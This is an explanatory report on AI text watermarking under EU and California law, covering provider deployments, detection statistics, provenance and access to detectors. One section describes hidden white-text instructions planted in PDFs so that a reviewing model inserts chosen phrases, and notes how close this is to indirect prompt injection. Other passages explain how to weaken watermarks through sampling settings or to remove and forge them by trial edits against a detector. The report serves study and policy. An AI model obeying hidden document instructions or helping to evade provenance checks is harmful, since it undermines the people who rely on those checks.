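California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool for those formats. It does not require marks in text. The state legislature postponed the Act's start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the same day the European duty starts.

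Recent papers on watermarking still cite US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order directed the Department of Commerce to study ways to label and detect synthetic content, including text, and to develop guidance on them. It did not require AI companies to watermark their models' output, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

### What providers had deployed by early December 2026

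Anthropic has the most detailed public record. It signed the Code as a provider of both models and systems, and by 3 December it had listed 19 models with text watermarks. The watermark works at the level of the model, so it is present in text from the Claude app, the programming tool Claude Code and companies' own software. This includes text from Claude accessed through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

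Text from six of the older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature or either of two related settings that control how the software picks the next token. A developer could therefore produce text with a weaker watermark, or none, without editing it.

Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide. Anthropic does not explain why on its help page, but the reach of the law is a plausible reason. A provider cannot know where a text will end up. For example, a press release drafted with Claude in Toronto may appear on a French news site. If Anthropic marked text only for users in Europe, unmarked text would still arrive there from elsewhere, and users in Europe could try to avoid the watermark by connecting through another country.

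The evidence about other companies is less complete. Anthropic wrote in August that "several other major AI providers" were also introducing text watermarks. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) also reported that major vendors had deployed them. The evidence is clearest for Google, because it was watermarking Gemini's text well before the law required it.

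Whether OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text is less certain. Around August, the newsletter God of Prompt reported that the company had not publicly deployed a text watermark in ChatGPT, although it had said it intended to. A newsletter is weak evidence, and outsiders cannot check the claim by reading ChatGPT's answers. Even if the report was right, OpenAI was not necessarily breaking the law, because systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and the report does not show what OpenAI had done by then.

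On 18 November, the European Commission's list of signatories to the Code contained 266 organisations, of which 103 had signed the section on marking. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among them, as were Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona. The list confirms that Meta and Mistral have promised to follow the Code, but not that their models' text carries a watermark.

xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were not on the list. That does not show that they fail to mark text, because they may comply without signing. But Chinese law does not push them towards a text watermark either, since a notice and metadata satisfy it.

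Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released models that anyone can download. Whoever runs a downloaded model controls the software that draws the tokens and can leave the watermark out. The legal duty applies to AI systems, so a company that builds a public chatbot on such a model has to mark its output even if the model's developer supplied no watermark. Someone who runs the model at home for private use has no such product to bring into compliance, and their text may circulate unmarked.

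### Why the watermark covers exempt text

The Guidelines exempt particular uses of a system, but a model-level watermark applies to everything the model writes. The software that draws the next token has no separate information about whether the text is a translation, a summary or an original essay, so it treats them all alike. Anthropic therefore says that the watermark applies to all text from supported models, including output from Claude Code, much of which is source code that needs no mark.

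The European Commission states that when a system can both generate text and make minor alterations, the marking duty does not extend to the minor alterations. To use this exemption, a provider would have to classify each request and switch the watermark off for the exempt ones. That is difficult when a user asks for a translation and two new paragraphs in the same message, or starts by asking for comma corrections and ends up changing the argument.

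Leaving translations unmarked would also make the watermark easy to remove. A user could ask the model for an essay in French and then for an English translation. The translation would have no watermark, even though the model had composed the essay. To prevent this, a provider would have to find out where the French text came from, for instance by testing it for a watermark before translating it.

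The penalties also encourage providers to watermark too much text. A company that leaves out a required watermark risks a fine, while the Guidelines do not forbid watermarks in exempt text. The European Commission's Code also encourages developers to build the watermark into the model, so that smaller companies that build products on that model can comply without a watermarking system of their own. As a result, customers of a translation agency that uses Claude receive watermarked text even if all the agency's work is exempt.

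A watermark therefore does not show that the law required one. If a job applicant used Claude, an employer who knows that the Guidelines exempt translations might wrongly conclude from the watermark that the application must be more than a translation.

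## What a detected watermark shows about authorship and provenance

A positive result supports only the claim that a model using this key probably chose some of the words in the text. Anthropic says its key can be used only to determine how likely it is that a text was "partly written by Claude". The claim is limited to some of the words because the detector adds up evidence from the whole text. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (Blanchet, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines detection as deciding whether the watermark survives in at least one token.

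A detected watermark does not show who prompted the model, or whether the model wrote the text or edited it. If two students hand in the same watermarked paragraph, the detector cannot show which of them asked Claude for it, or whether both copied it from a website. Anthropic states that the watermark does not change who owns a text or who is legally responsible for it. If an editor checks an AI-drafted article and takes responsibility for every sentence, the watermark does not show her review.

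Some fiction writers feared that a watermark would make their edited work look machine-made and ruin their reputations. In CREATe's *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think* (2026), Lilian Edwards, an honorary professor at the University of Glasgow, responds that Article 50(2) exists to alert readers to possible AI involvement, not to tell them who wrote a text. She regards false conclusions from a watermark as a problem of social norms rather than Anthropic's fault. That is fair to Anthropic, which has published the limits of its method, but it doesn't help novelists whose publishers haven't read about those limits.

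### How much the model contributed

A high score does not mean that the model wrote most of the text. For example, assume that half the vocabulary is green in a green-list test, 80% of the model's words are green, and each word is one token. A 200-word text written entirely by the model then has an expected z of 8.5. An 800-word essay has the same expected z if the model chose 400 of the words and a person chose the rest.

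The share of green tokens helps separate these cases, since it is 80% in the short text and 65% in the essay. But a model writing predictable prose might also produce 65% green tokens without human help. To tell the two apart, a checker needs to know how much choice the model had at each token, which can't be determined from the finished text alone. Statisticians have developed ways to estimate the share of words that still carry a watermark. Even an exact figure would measure only wording, and a person may have supplied all the ideas.

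For co-written text, it would be more useful to know which parts came from the model, as *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human--LLM Coauthored Text* (2026) argues. The paper also notes that methods which label whole sentences miss a change of author within a sentence. The European Commission's Code lets providers report the proportion or location of AI-generated text but does not require them to.

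Blanchet and colleagues studied how precisely a detector could locate the watermark. They compared detection with two harder tasks: finding at least some watermarked tokens with few mistakes ("discovery"), and separating nearly all watermarked tokens from the others ("classification"). Their theory covers Gumbel sampling in very long texts and methods that judge each token by its own score. In a text of n tokens, the watermark survives in a share of about n^(−p). The model gives a probability of about n^(−q) to everything except its favourite word, and it has about n^α unlikely alternatives. Apart from borderline cases, detection is possible when

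p + q < 1 and 2p + q < 1 + α

while discovery requires

p + q < 1 and p < α

For example, let n be 10,000, p 0.5, q 0.3 and α 0.4. About 100 tokens still carry the watermark, the model's most likely word typically has a probability of 94%, and there are about 40 unlikely alternatives. The conditions for detection hold, but discovery is impossible because p is larger than α. The detector can show that the text contains the watermark but cannot reliably identify even one token that carries it. The theorem describes what happens as texts get longer, so it is only a rough guide at this length.

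A watermark can't reliably show which tokens in a mixed essay came from the model and which from a person, because many watermarked tokens have the same values as ordinary ones. In Gumbel sampling, the key assigns each token a number r between 0 and 1. This number exceeds 0.9 for 10% of tokens chosen without the key, and for 19% of tokens that the model chose from two equally likely options. If a person wrote half the tokens in an essay and the model chose the other half in this way, selecting the tokens above 0.9 finds less than a fifth of the model's tokens, and about a third of those selected are the person's. A lower cut-off finds more of the model's tokens but also selects more of the person's.

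Despite the proof, a detector may still be able to locate longer passages, because it can pool evidence from neighbouring tokens. Blanchet and colleagues also built a token-level method that outperformed two earlier ones on text altered by random substitutions, insertions and deletions. A checker may therefore have good grounds to say that a model wrote a particular paragraph, but not that it chose a particular word.

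### What a flag means for one person

A hypothetical detector catches 90% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. For simplicity, all the AI-written texts come from the model whose key the detector uses. In a set of 1,000 texts, the share of flagged texts that are AI-written depends heavily on how many AI-written texts the set contains.

| AI-written texts | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
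|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 9 | about 10 | 48% |

A flag from this detector multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by 90, which is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. If one text in ten is AI-written, the odds rise from 1:9 to 10:1. If one in a hundred is, they rise from 1:99 to roughly even. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million documents, of which one in a thousand is watermarked. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector produces 900 correct flags and 999 false ones because so few of the documents are watermarked.

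When a teacher judges one student, nobody knows the right starting odds that the student used AI. The share of AI-written essays across the university may be a poor guide to a student who wrote under supervision, or to one whose classmates all used Claude. Even if 91% of flags are correct, about one flagged student in eleven did not use the model. Repeated testing also adds risk. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a student who hands in ten essays written without AI has almost a 10% chance of being flagged at least once, if the errors are independent.

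A stricter threshold can largely solve this problem. At the theoretical rate of 3 in 100,000 discussed earlier, the 990 human-written texts in the second row would produce an average of 0.03 false flags instead of 10. If the detector still caught 9 of the 10 AI-written texts, more than 99% of its flags would be correct. This assumes that the actual false-positive rate matches the theoretical one, which it may not in repetitive writing. But with a threshold this strict, a teacher's mistake is more likely to come from misreading a real watermark, such as one left by permitted editing, than from relying on a chance match.

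Phan and colleagues warn that checking a text against several companies' keys also raises the false-positive rate. With 20 independent keys and a 1% false-positive rate for each, 18% of unwatermarked texts would match at least one key. With a rate of 3 in 100,000 per key, only 0.06% would. A shared detection service therefore needs to set its threshold based on the combined false-positive rate across all its keys.

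### Why a negative result proves little

A text without a detectable watermark may be human-written, but it may also be AI-written text that is too short or heavily edited, or that came from a model with a different key or no watermark. Suppose that, of the 100 AI-written texts in the first row of the table, only 50 came from the model whose key the checker has. The detector flags 45 of those and almost none of the other 50, so about 55 of the 945 or so texts it doesn't flag are AI-written. A negative result lowers the chance that a text is AI-written only from 10% to about 6%.

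This assumption is realistic. In August 2026, OpenAI's content provenance page listed images and audio as supported formats, but not text, according to Search Engine Journal's *Claude’s Watermark Confirms AI Output, Not Authorship*. The article also predicts that clients, universities and marketplaces will soon ask for proof that a person wrote a text, but a negative watermark test cannot provide that proof.

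Failing to find a watermark is more useful for checking a claim that a text came from a particular model. An unedited answer from a recent Claude model containing 1,000 words of ordinary prose should have a watermark that is easy to find. If a campaign group publishes a text as such an answer and it has no detectable watermark, that is good evidence that the group altered the text or got it elsewhere.

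### Räz on authorship and the power to certify it

Whether choosing the words makes a model an author depends on what authorship means. Räz (2024), in *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks*, develops a definition that covers both people and machines. In its final version, an author is an entity that produced the relevant aspects of a text without merely reproducing them. The kind of text and its context determine which aspects are relevant. Räz rejects defining the author as the person who wrote the text down, because Dostoevsky dictated some of his novels and copying the Bible does not make anyone its author.

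This definition does not require intention or any other mental ability, so a language model can qualify as an author. It also gives the author no legal or moral status. Many scientific journals, however, require authors to approve the text and take responsibility for it, which excludes models.

Räz argues that private watermarks would give companies too much power over authorship. People normally accept the name on a text unless evidence contradicts it. But if only the company has the key, almost nobody else could have produced the pattern, so the company holds a "private proof of authorship". It can announce that its model wrote a text and not let anyone check the evidence.

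A company could therefore falsely claim or falsely deny that its model wrote a text. Räz imagines an AI company that faces costly regulation and falsely announces that its model wrote part of the dissertation of the official responsible. He admits that the scenario is a bit contrived, and a copy of the dissertation from before the model existed would refute the accusation. A company could also sell "ghostwriting access", which provides output that its public detector will not recognise, and then deny that its model wrote the text.

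Anthropic says that its watermark shows nothing about authorship, and Räz's own definition supports this. The key can show at most where the wording came from, and wording is not always the relevant aspect. It is central to a sonnet, but in a laboratory report the experiment, data and conclusions may matter more. A student who supplied all three could be the author of those aspects even if Claude wrote every sentence. Räz allows for such a division, as when one scientist provides the ideas for a paper and another writes it up.

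The disclaimer only partly addresses his concern. Anthropic still controls the finding that Claude was involved, and a university can treat that finding as a decision about authorship despite the disclaimer. A student who disputes the finding cannot repeat the test without access to the detector, and even with access would have to trust Anthropic's software.

### Texts that pass through several hands

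A provenance record should show the steps a text went through and their order, but watermarks preserve little of this. For example, suppose one company's model drafts a 600-token charity appeal, an employee revises it, and a second company's model rewrites part of it. The final version keeps 300 tokens from the first model, 200 from the second and 100 from the employee. If both companies use the green-list method and 80% of their models' tokens are green, the z-score is about 7.3 with the first company's key and 4.9 with the second's. Someone with both keys would learn that both models contributed, but not which came first or that a person revised the text in between. The real scores would be slightly lower because tokens next to an edit can lose their watermark.

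If the second model had rewritten the whole appeal, the first watermark would probably have disappeared. A watermark is therefore better evidence of which model last rewrote a text than of which model first drafted it. Phan and colleagues describe longer chains, in which one model summarises another's answer, someone puts the summary into a report, and a third system translates it. Each step can weaken the watermark. Most studies test one kind of change at a time, so researchers know little about the combined effect.

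Quotation can also mislead a checker. A columnist might quote 300 tokens of Claude's output in a 1,200-token article that criticises it. Under the same assumptions, the article would have a z of 5.2, above a threshold of 4, even though she wrote everything outside the quotation marks. The checker should remove the quotation and test the rest.

A watermark that survives editing also cannot prove that the model wrote the current wording. If Claude writes a medicine leaflet and someone changes "5 mg" to "50 mg", nearly all the evidence of Claude's involvement remains, but Claude did not write the dangerous dose. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a second, fragile watermark with its own key, which breaks when someone changes the visible text. The detector reports whether a text is intact, altered or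 unwatermarked. *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking* (Xie, Siddeek and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed pattern of word groups to find where the edits are. Both methods can reveal changes, but neither can show whether the person who made them meant to falsify the text or improve it.

People can also imitate a watermark in text that the model did not write, so a watermark alone cannot prove origin.

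### Watermarks, signed metadata and provider logs

Signed metadata and provider logs can answer some of the questions that a watermark leaves open.

| Question | Text watermark | Signed metadata | Log of the provider's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which company's model was involved? | Probable answer | Yes, if recorded | Yes, if the text matches an entry |
| When did it produce the text? | No | Usually | Yes, if entries have dates |
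| What did the model do? | No | Sometimes | No, without the prompt |
| Does the evidence survive copying into an email? | Yes | No | Yes, while the provider keeps the entry |

Under the European Commission's Code, metadata must state whether a file's content is AI-generated or manipulated. The Code also encourages providers to name the system and the kind of change it made. When an AI system transforms a file that already has metadata, the provider should preserve that metadata where technically feasible. Metadata can therefore record several tools and when each was used, which a watermark cannot do. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news media, considers C2PA's technology the only one that meets the Code's criteria for signed metadata.

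The signature shows who signed the record and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the record is complete. If someone copies Claude's answer into a new Word document and saves it, the new file has no record of Claude's involvement.

A log can provide the strongest evidence about wording. If 500 consecutive words match an entry, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the match shows exactly which passages the person kept. But the Code restricts logging to the system's output and requires providers to give users control over what is stored and for how long. Without the prompt, a translation of the user's own essay looks the same in the log as an essay the model composed from a one-line request. The user's drafts and chat history are better evidence of which of the two it was.

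*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) suggests that watermarks and signed provenance records together could provide robust evidence that a particular model or platform was involved. Phan and colleagues recommend treating a watermark in serious cases as one piece of evidence, not as proof of authorship or intent. The European Commission's Code requires providers to offer a signed copy of each detection result, with the time and a digital fingerprint of the tested text, so that an appeal panel can confirm that the result belongs to the essay it is reviewing.

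### A long, lightly edited text from a known model

A positive result is most convincing when the text is long and at most lightly edited, and the checker knows which model to test for. Räz cites a guarantee from Kirchenbauer and colleagues for 200-token texts with fairly high entropy. At a threshold of z = 4, their detector misses fewer than 1.4% of watermarked texts and wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 others. Such a flag multiplies the odds that the model was involved by more than 30,000. Even if only one text in a thousand came from the model, a flagged text would have a 97% chance of having come from it.

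If 80% of 1,000 tokens were green, z would be 19, which chance could not plausibly explain. The high green share would also suggest that the model chose most of the wording. Anthropic has not published error rates for Claude's detector, so these figures are only a guide to how strong its evidence could be.

A result like this would be strong evidence against a student's claim that no AI helped with the wording of her essay, but not against a claim that Claude translated it.

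## How far watermarks help to detect misuse

Watermarks work best against people who make little effort to hide their use of AI. Someone who fills a website with unedited chatbot articles publishes long stretches of watermarked text, while an organised propaganda group can rewrite its text or choose a model without a watermark. Students and reviewers who break a rule against AI fall in between, because some edit the model's output and others paste it in unchanged.

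Editing made OpenAI's text watermark much harder to detect in the company's tests. OpenAI announced the watermark on 5 October 2026, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. After a quarter of the words were changed, it found only 17%. Rewriting and translation weaken any text watermark to some degree.

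### Careless bulk publishing

Suppose a shopping site suspects that one account's 50 product reviews, each about 200 tokens long, came from a chatbot. The detector should flag about 40 of them if they are unedited output from a model with OpenAI's watermark, and at most one if a person wrote them all. The site can therefore be nearly certain about the account without being certain about any single review.

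A classifier's results are harder to combine in this way, because it tends to misjudge the same people repeatedly. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* that a feature may be rare in human writing on average but habitual for one person, so a test based on it would wrongly flag that person every time. Chance matches with a watermark key don't depend on a writer's style, although stock phrases repeated across reviews can still cause repeated errors. However, a classifier can also recognise text from models without a watermark.

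Unlike the shopping site, the AI company can see that an account asked for hundreds of five-star reviews of products from the same seller, which is much stronger evidence of the purpose than a watermark. But the company usually can't see where the reviews end up. A watermark gives the site a reason to contact that company. The company would then have to search its logs for the account, because neither OpenAI's watermark nor Claude's identifies the user.

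### Students and reviewers who break a rule

A student who hands in an unedited 600-word answer from a watermarked chatbot is easy to catch, but one who reworks every sentence will probably escape detection. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that a teacher might accept this limitation, regarding such extensive rewriting as real engagement with the subject.

Logs are better evidence when the school runs the AI system itself. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, expects schools to make more use of self-contained systems whose logs tutors can read. These logs can show whether a student asked for an explanation or a finished essay, but they cover only that system, and the student can use another chatbot at home. A watermark helps to identify text from the other chatbot if that chatbot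 adds one and the school can have the text checked with its detector.

A watermark is most useful as evidence when a rule bans AI completely, because it cannot show what kind of help a student asked for.

### Organised deception

People who run a network of fake accounts expect platforms and AI companies to look for them, so they have good reason to avoid watermarked models. Many of their texts are also too short to carry a detectable watermark, since a scam message or a political comment rarely reaches 200 tokens. An investigator who finds no watermark therefore learns almost nothing about whether AI wrote the text.

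A positive result can be a useful lead if someone in the network has been careless, but someone may also have planted the watermark deliberately. Puccetti warns that someone could edit malicious content into a watermarked text without removing the mark, making the provider appear to be the source. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, add that in most current schemes anyone who holds the detector's key can also produce text with the same watermark.

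Account monitoring is more useful against such groups because it records conduct, such as what the accounts ask for and whether they act together. Rewriting the text afterwards does not erase those records. But if a group runs a model on its own computers, no AI company has records of its activity, and investigators have to rely on what social media platforms know about the accounts that post the text.

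### Text from models without a watermark

A detector can catch only text from models that add the watermark it looks for. If 60% of misused texts come from such models and the detector finds 80% of those, it catches 48% of the misused texts. If users also edit their texts enough that the detector finds only 17% of the watermarked ones, it catches about 10%. These figures are optimistic, because people who plan to break a rule have more reason than others to choose a model without a watermark.

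OpenAI's rollout leaves large gaps. According to Rijo, the company planned to watermark text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex for eligible EU users in the weeks after the announcement, and it did not make the watermark a default elsewhere. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can turn it on for some models in any country, but it is off by default. A business that uses these models to generate fake reviews can therefore leave it off.

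Watermarks are harder to apply to text from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Puccetti notes that individuals can also retrain these models on fairly small amounts of data to change their behaviour, and considers several of them comparable in performance to closed models. A spam site doesn't need the best model available anyway.

Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, shows that watermarking is limited more by who controls the software than by the technique. Mistral reports detection rates of 91–95% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the watermark depends on the software that draws the tokens, and anyone running a downloaded copy of the model controls that software.

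One possible answer is to train the model itself to produce the watermark. Liu and colleagues cite research in which a model trained on another model's watermarked text began to produce the watermark too. In an open model, the watermark would then be part of the weights, the numbers that users download, so it would appear whichever software they used to generate text. Further training might still weaken it, and open models already in circulation would not gain it.

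Older models leave a smaller gap, which is closing as providers add watermarks to them. However, the text they have already produced will stay unmarked. An article that Claude wrote in June 2026 has no watermark, and a website can go on republishing it for years. Providers outside the EU's rules are a more lasting problem, because the AI Act doesn't require a company with no users in the EU to mark anything.

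### Why providers gain little from catching misuse

Liu and colleagues argue that these gaps result from incentives. A watermark that exposes misuse benefits schools, readers and the public, but the provider pays for it. People who dislike having their text marked can move to a competitor or run an open model at home, so a responsible provider may lose customers while the misuse continues elsewhere. Phan and colleagues also note that the party that pays to embed a watermark may not be the one that benefits from checking it.

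Liu and colleagues also discuss the opposing view, that watermarks should be compulsory, like seat belts. The harm from misuse is spread over so many people that no single company has a strong financial reason to prevent it, so supporters want legal duties with penalties. Liu and colleagues accept that regulation has a role but consider it slow, uneven between countries and not enough by itself.

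Events in 2026 support parts of both arguments. Several companies introduced text watermarks once EU law required marking, which the market had not led them to do in earlier years. But OpenAI made its watermark a default only in the EU. Anthropic said in August that it was watermarking text worldwide because it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region, and that it would keep evaluating other approaches. The law does not seem to have given providers a reason of their own to do more than it requires.

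Liu and colleagues therefore look for uses that benefit whoever adds the watermark. The simplest is cleaning training data. Models trained on too much machine-written text can deteriorate, so a developer wants to recognise its own models' output when it collects text from the web. It can keep the detector private, and it needn't worry much about edited text, because human editing makes the text more suitable for training. But it can recognise only its own models' output unless companies share keys or detectors. Liu and colleagues also warn that in public rankings where people compare anonymous answers, a dishonest developer could use the watermark to recognise its own model's answers and vote for them.

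Users might also want a watermark they control. A university could have a commercial model summarise restricted documents and watermark each summary with a key that only the research team holds. If a summary leaked, the team could trace it to a document or a person. This requires a watermark that encodes an identifier, and reading an identifier takes far more evidence than detecting whether a watermark is present. Susser and colleagues doubt that text usually offers enough choice of words for a strong personal watermark, so the idea is more promising for long reports than for a leaked paragraph.

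### Hidden instructions in documents

In the third use that Liu and colleagues propose, which they call in-context watermarking, a teacher or conference organiser hides an instruction in a document, for example in white text on a white page. A person reading the document doesn't see it, but a model that receives the file may follow it and put an agreed signal in its answer. The AI company doesn't need to add anything. The method can work with any model that follows the instruction, including an open-weight one, so it avoids much of the coverage problem.

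The organiser must have no stake in the result, because authors who hid instructions in their own papers could use them to discredit unfavourable reviews.

Rao and colleagues tested hidden instructions as a way to detect model-written peer reviews. In one version, the instruction was to begin the review with an invented citation with a random surname and year. On average, 98.6% of the model-written reviews contained the citation. In another version, the instruction specified the review's first five words, chosen from 1,200 possible combinations.

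Such a phrase can still turn up by accident. If the chance is 1 in 1,200 per review, 10,000 honest reviews could produce about eight false accusations. Rao and colleagues therefore control the "family-wise error rate", the probability of wrongly flagging even one review in the set. They can calculate an upper limit on this probability, however reviewers normally write, because the organisers choose the phrase at random. In tests on more than 10,000 reviews, their method produced no false positives.

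### How ICML caught reviewers who used AI

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used this method in 2026, when it had two policies for reviewers. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review. No reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes what the organisers did next.

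The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each submitted paper and hid an instruction in the PDF for a model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion. An honest review may contain several phrases from the dictionary and so have more than one chance of a match, but the organisers estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one of all the Policy A reviews at 0.0001.

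The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 Policy A reviewers, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. A person then inspected every flagged review to make sure the reviewer had not simply mentioned the hidden instruction. The organisers did not use style classifiers, and they did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

ICML deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews, along with everything those reviewers had submitted. The conference requires authors to nominate a "reciprocal reviewer" for each paper, so that authors share the work of reviewing. These reviewers received the heaviest penalty. Because 398 of them had broken the policy, ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, even when co-authors had followed the rules.

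The evidence was unusually strong. Reviewers had agreed to a complete ban, so the organisers did not have to work out what kind of help a model had given. The phrases also tied each review to one PDF. A reviewer who wrote a review alone and then asked a chatbot to correct the grammar, without uploading the paper, would have broken Policy A without triggering the check. An ordinary text watermark might have flagged that review if the model had changed enough of the wording.

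The number of reviewers caught is nevertheless a minimum. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the measure was easy to get around and publicly known for almost the whole review period. It mainly caught people who gave the PDF to a model and pasted the answer into the form. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. At exactly 80%, the 795 flagged reviews would correspond to about 1,000 written this way.

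Researchers disagree about whether conferences should use hidden prompts to catch AI-written peer reviews. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), one critic, Atito, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers and leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and helped develop the method, called it viable and reported overwhelming support from researchers.

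The method may also become less reliable, because providers have strong security reasons to stop models from obeying hidden text. *SemTrace* (2026) points out that the method is closely related to indirect prompt injection, an attack in which a model mistakes text inside a document for a command. A model that resists such attacks may also ignore hidden instructions from conference organisers. Liu and colleagues, however, think that providers will support the method because they want models to follow instructions well. *SemTrace* itself uses a less conspicuous signal. Its hidden instructions influence which of two true facts from the document the model mentions, and software then checks the answer for those choices, but this still depends on the model following the instructions.

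### Whether partial coverage is worth having

Susser and colleagues defend imperfect watermarks as a form of friction that can make misuse slower and more expensive, even if it doesn't prevent every case. They argue that even skilled attackers would find it complicated to disable watermarks at scale. The argument is good for careless users, who often won't bother to edit the text or change models. It is weaker for organised groups, which can switch to an unmarked model once and avoid the watermark in everything they write afterwards.

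Watermarking also creates friction for people who have done nothing wrong. An office worker in Lisbon who uses the standard ChatGPT app may send out watermarked letters, while a spammer who builds on OpenAI's models can leave the watermark off. If employers or editors treat the watermark as a sign of dishonesty, the worker is harmed by a measure that the spammer avoids.

Susser and colleagues warn that readers may assume that posts without a flag are real, although these will include most of the AI-written posts from people who tried to hide their use of AI. They also fear that policymakers could use watermarks as an easy way to appear to have dealt with the problem.

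They propose instead to use watermarks mainly to measure how much AI-written text a platform or university receives, much as health authorities test wastewater to track a disease without testing each person. A university that found a sharp rise could change how it sets assignments instead of accusing individual students of misconduct. Since nobody would be penalized over a single result, students would have less reason to evade the watermark, and a false positive would do little harm.

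For example, a platform might test a random sample of 10,000 posts with a detector that finds 80% of watermarked posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If it flags 890, the best estimate is that 1,000 posts, or 10%, came from watermarked models. The estimate depends on how much people edit the text. If users had rewritten half of those 1,000 posts enough to cut detection to 17%, the detector would flag only about 575, and the same calculation would put the share at 6%. Neither figure would include posts from unmarked models, so an apparent fall in AI-written text could mean that users had switched to unmarked models.

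## Who can run the detector and who judges its result

To test a text for a watermark, someone needs the provider's secret key or access to a detector that uses it. The provider can open its detector to everyone or only to organisations it approves. Opening it to everyone makes the watermark easier to remove and forge, but restricting it can leave a person accused of using AI with no way to check the accusation.

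### Open and restricted detection

With an open detector, a reader could check a suspicious letter, and a student could check her own essay before handing it in. Many more people could also notice the detector's mistakes.

But a detector that gives exact scores also lets people find out which edits work. Suppose a 200-token text contains 160 green tokens, which gives a z of 8.5, and the threshold is 4. Someone with access to the detector can try one synonym at a time and keep only the changes that lower the score. If each of these turns a green token red, 32 changes are enough. Without the detector, the same person has to replace words blindly, including some that are already red, and half of the replacements will be green. Each change then removes only 0.3 green tokens on average, so it takes about 107 changes to get below the threshold. This ignores the effect of each change on the colour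 of the next token. A forger can instead keep the changes that raise the score until a human-written text seems to come from the model.

*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) proposes keeping the key secret and offering two levels of access. The public would get a limited number of checks, and accredited auditors would get a higher limit. The paper also warns that records of who checked which texts could be used for surveillance, so it proposes limits on how long providers keep these records and what they use them for.

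Releasing the detector as a downloadable program would usually reveal its key. Cryptographers have designed watermarks that avoid this by hiding a digital signature in the text. A secret key creates the signature and a public key checks it, so having the public key doesn't let anyone forge the watermark. Anyone can still remove the watermark by editing the text until the signature no longer verifies.

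Restricting access to the detector gives the provider a lot of power. In *Text Watermarking* (2026), the software developer Tim Bray expected providers to offer a checking service, but thought they might refuse people who they felt had no right to use it or who had not paid enough. Räz's worry about private proof of authorship applies here too, since a company that controls every check can also control what outsiders learn about its mistakes.

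A provider could let an accused student have an essay checked once, through the university or an independent office, without giving much help to someone trying to remove watermarks. Removing a watermark by trial and error takes many checks of slightly different texts, while the student needs only one check of an essay that already exists.

### What the Code and the Guidelines require

The European Commission's Code of Practice generally requires signatories to offer detection free of charge, and to let the public check any content the public may see. But a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if its detector is expensive to run.

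Watermarks in free-form text are an exception, because signatories may restrict checks for them to "verified expert end-users with a legitimate need". The Code's examples are regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, trusted flaggers (organisations with a recognised role in reporting illegal content), independent researchers, educational and research organisations, and civil society groups. They get unlimited free checks. The list includes universities, but not students, employers or defence lawyers. It is open-ended, so a provider could admit them, but the Code does not require this.

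The Code justifies the exception by the risk of misleading results, not the risk of attack. This concern is reasonable for casual readers, who might take a flag as proof, but being on the list does not give a journalist statistical training. The restriction must end once more reliable detectors have become standard, but the Code sets no date. Providers may still object then, because a very reliable detector would be just as useful to someone testing whether edits evade detection.

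The European Commission (2026) favours wider access in the Guidelines it published in July. It interprets the law as requiring detection to be available to anyone who may be exposed to the content. It prefers standard tools that people can run on their own devices, and accepts a company's own detector only as a temporary solution. However, it lets providers rely on a code that the authorities have judged adequate, which should protect signatories that use the exception.

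The Code also requires a replacement detector to recognise text that the company marked earlier, so a company that changes its key has to keep testing for the old one. If a company stops offering a detector without replacing it, for instance because it has closed, it must give the detector to the supervisory authorities.

### Detectors available by December 2026

In August, Anthropic promised that a detection API, an interface that lets other software submit text, would be available "soon". By 3 December it was available only as a private preview. The three companies with the clearest public terms all let anyone check some kinds of file, but not text.

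| Company | Access to text detection | Who may use it | What anyone can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private preview, on application | The Code's expert groups and some business customers | Signed metadata in files |
| OpenAI | Free, on application | Research, academic and similar institutions that study text provenance or detection | Images, audio and PDFs |
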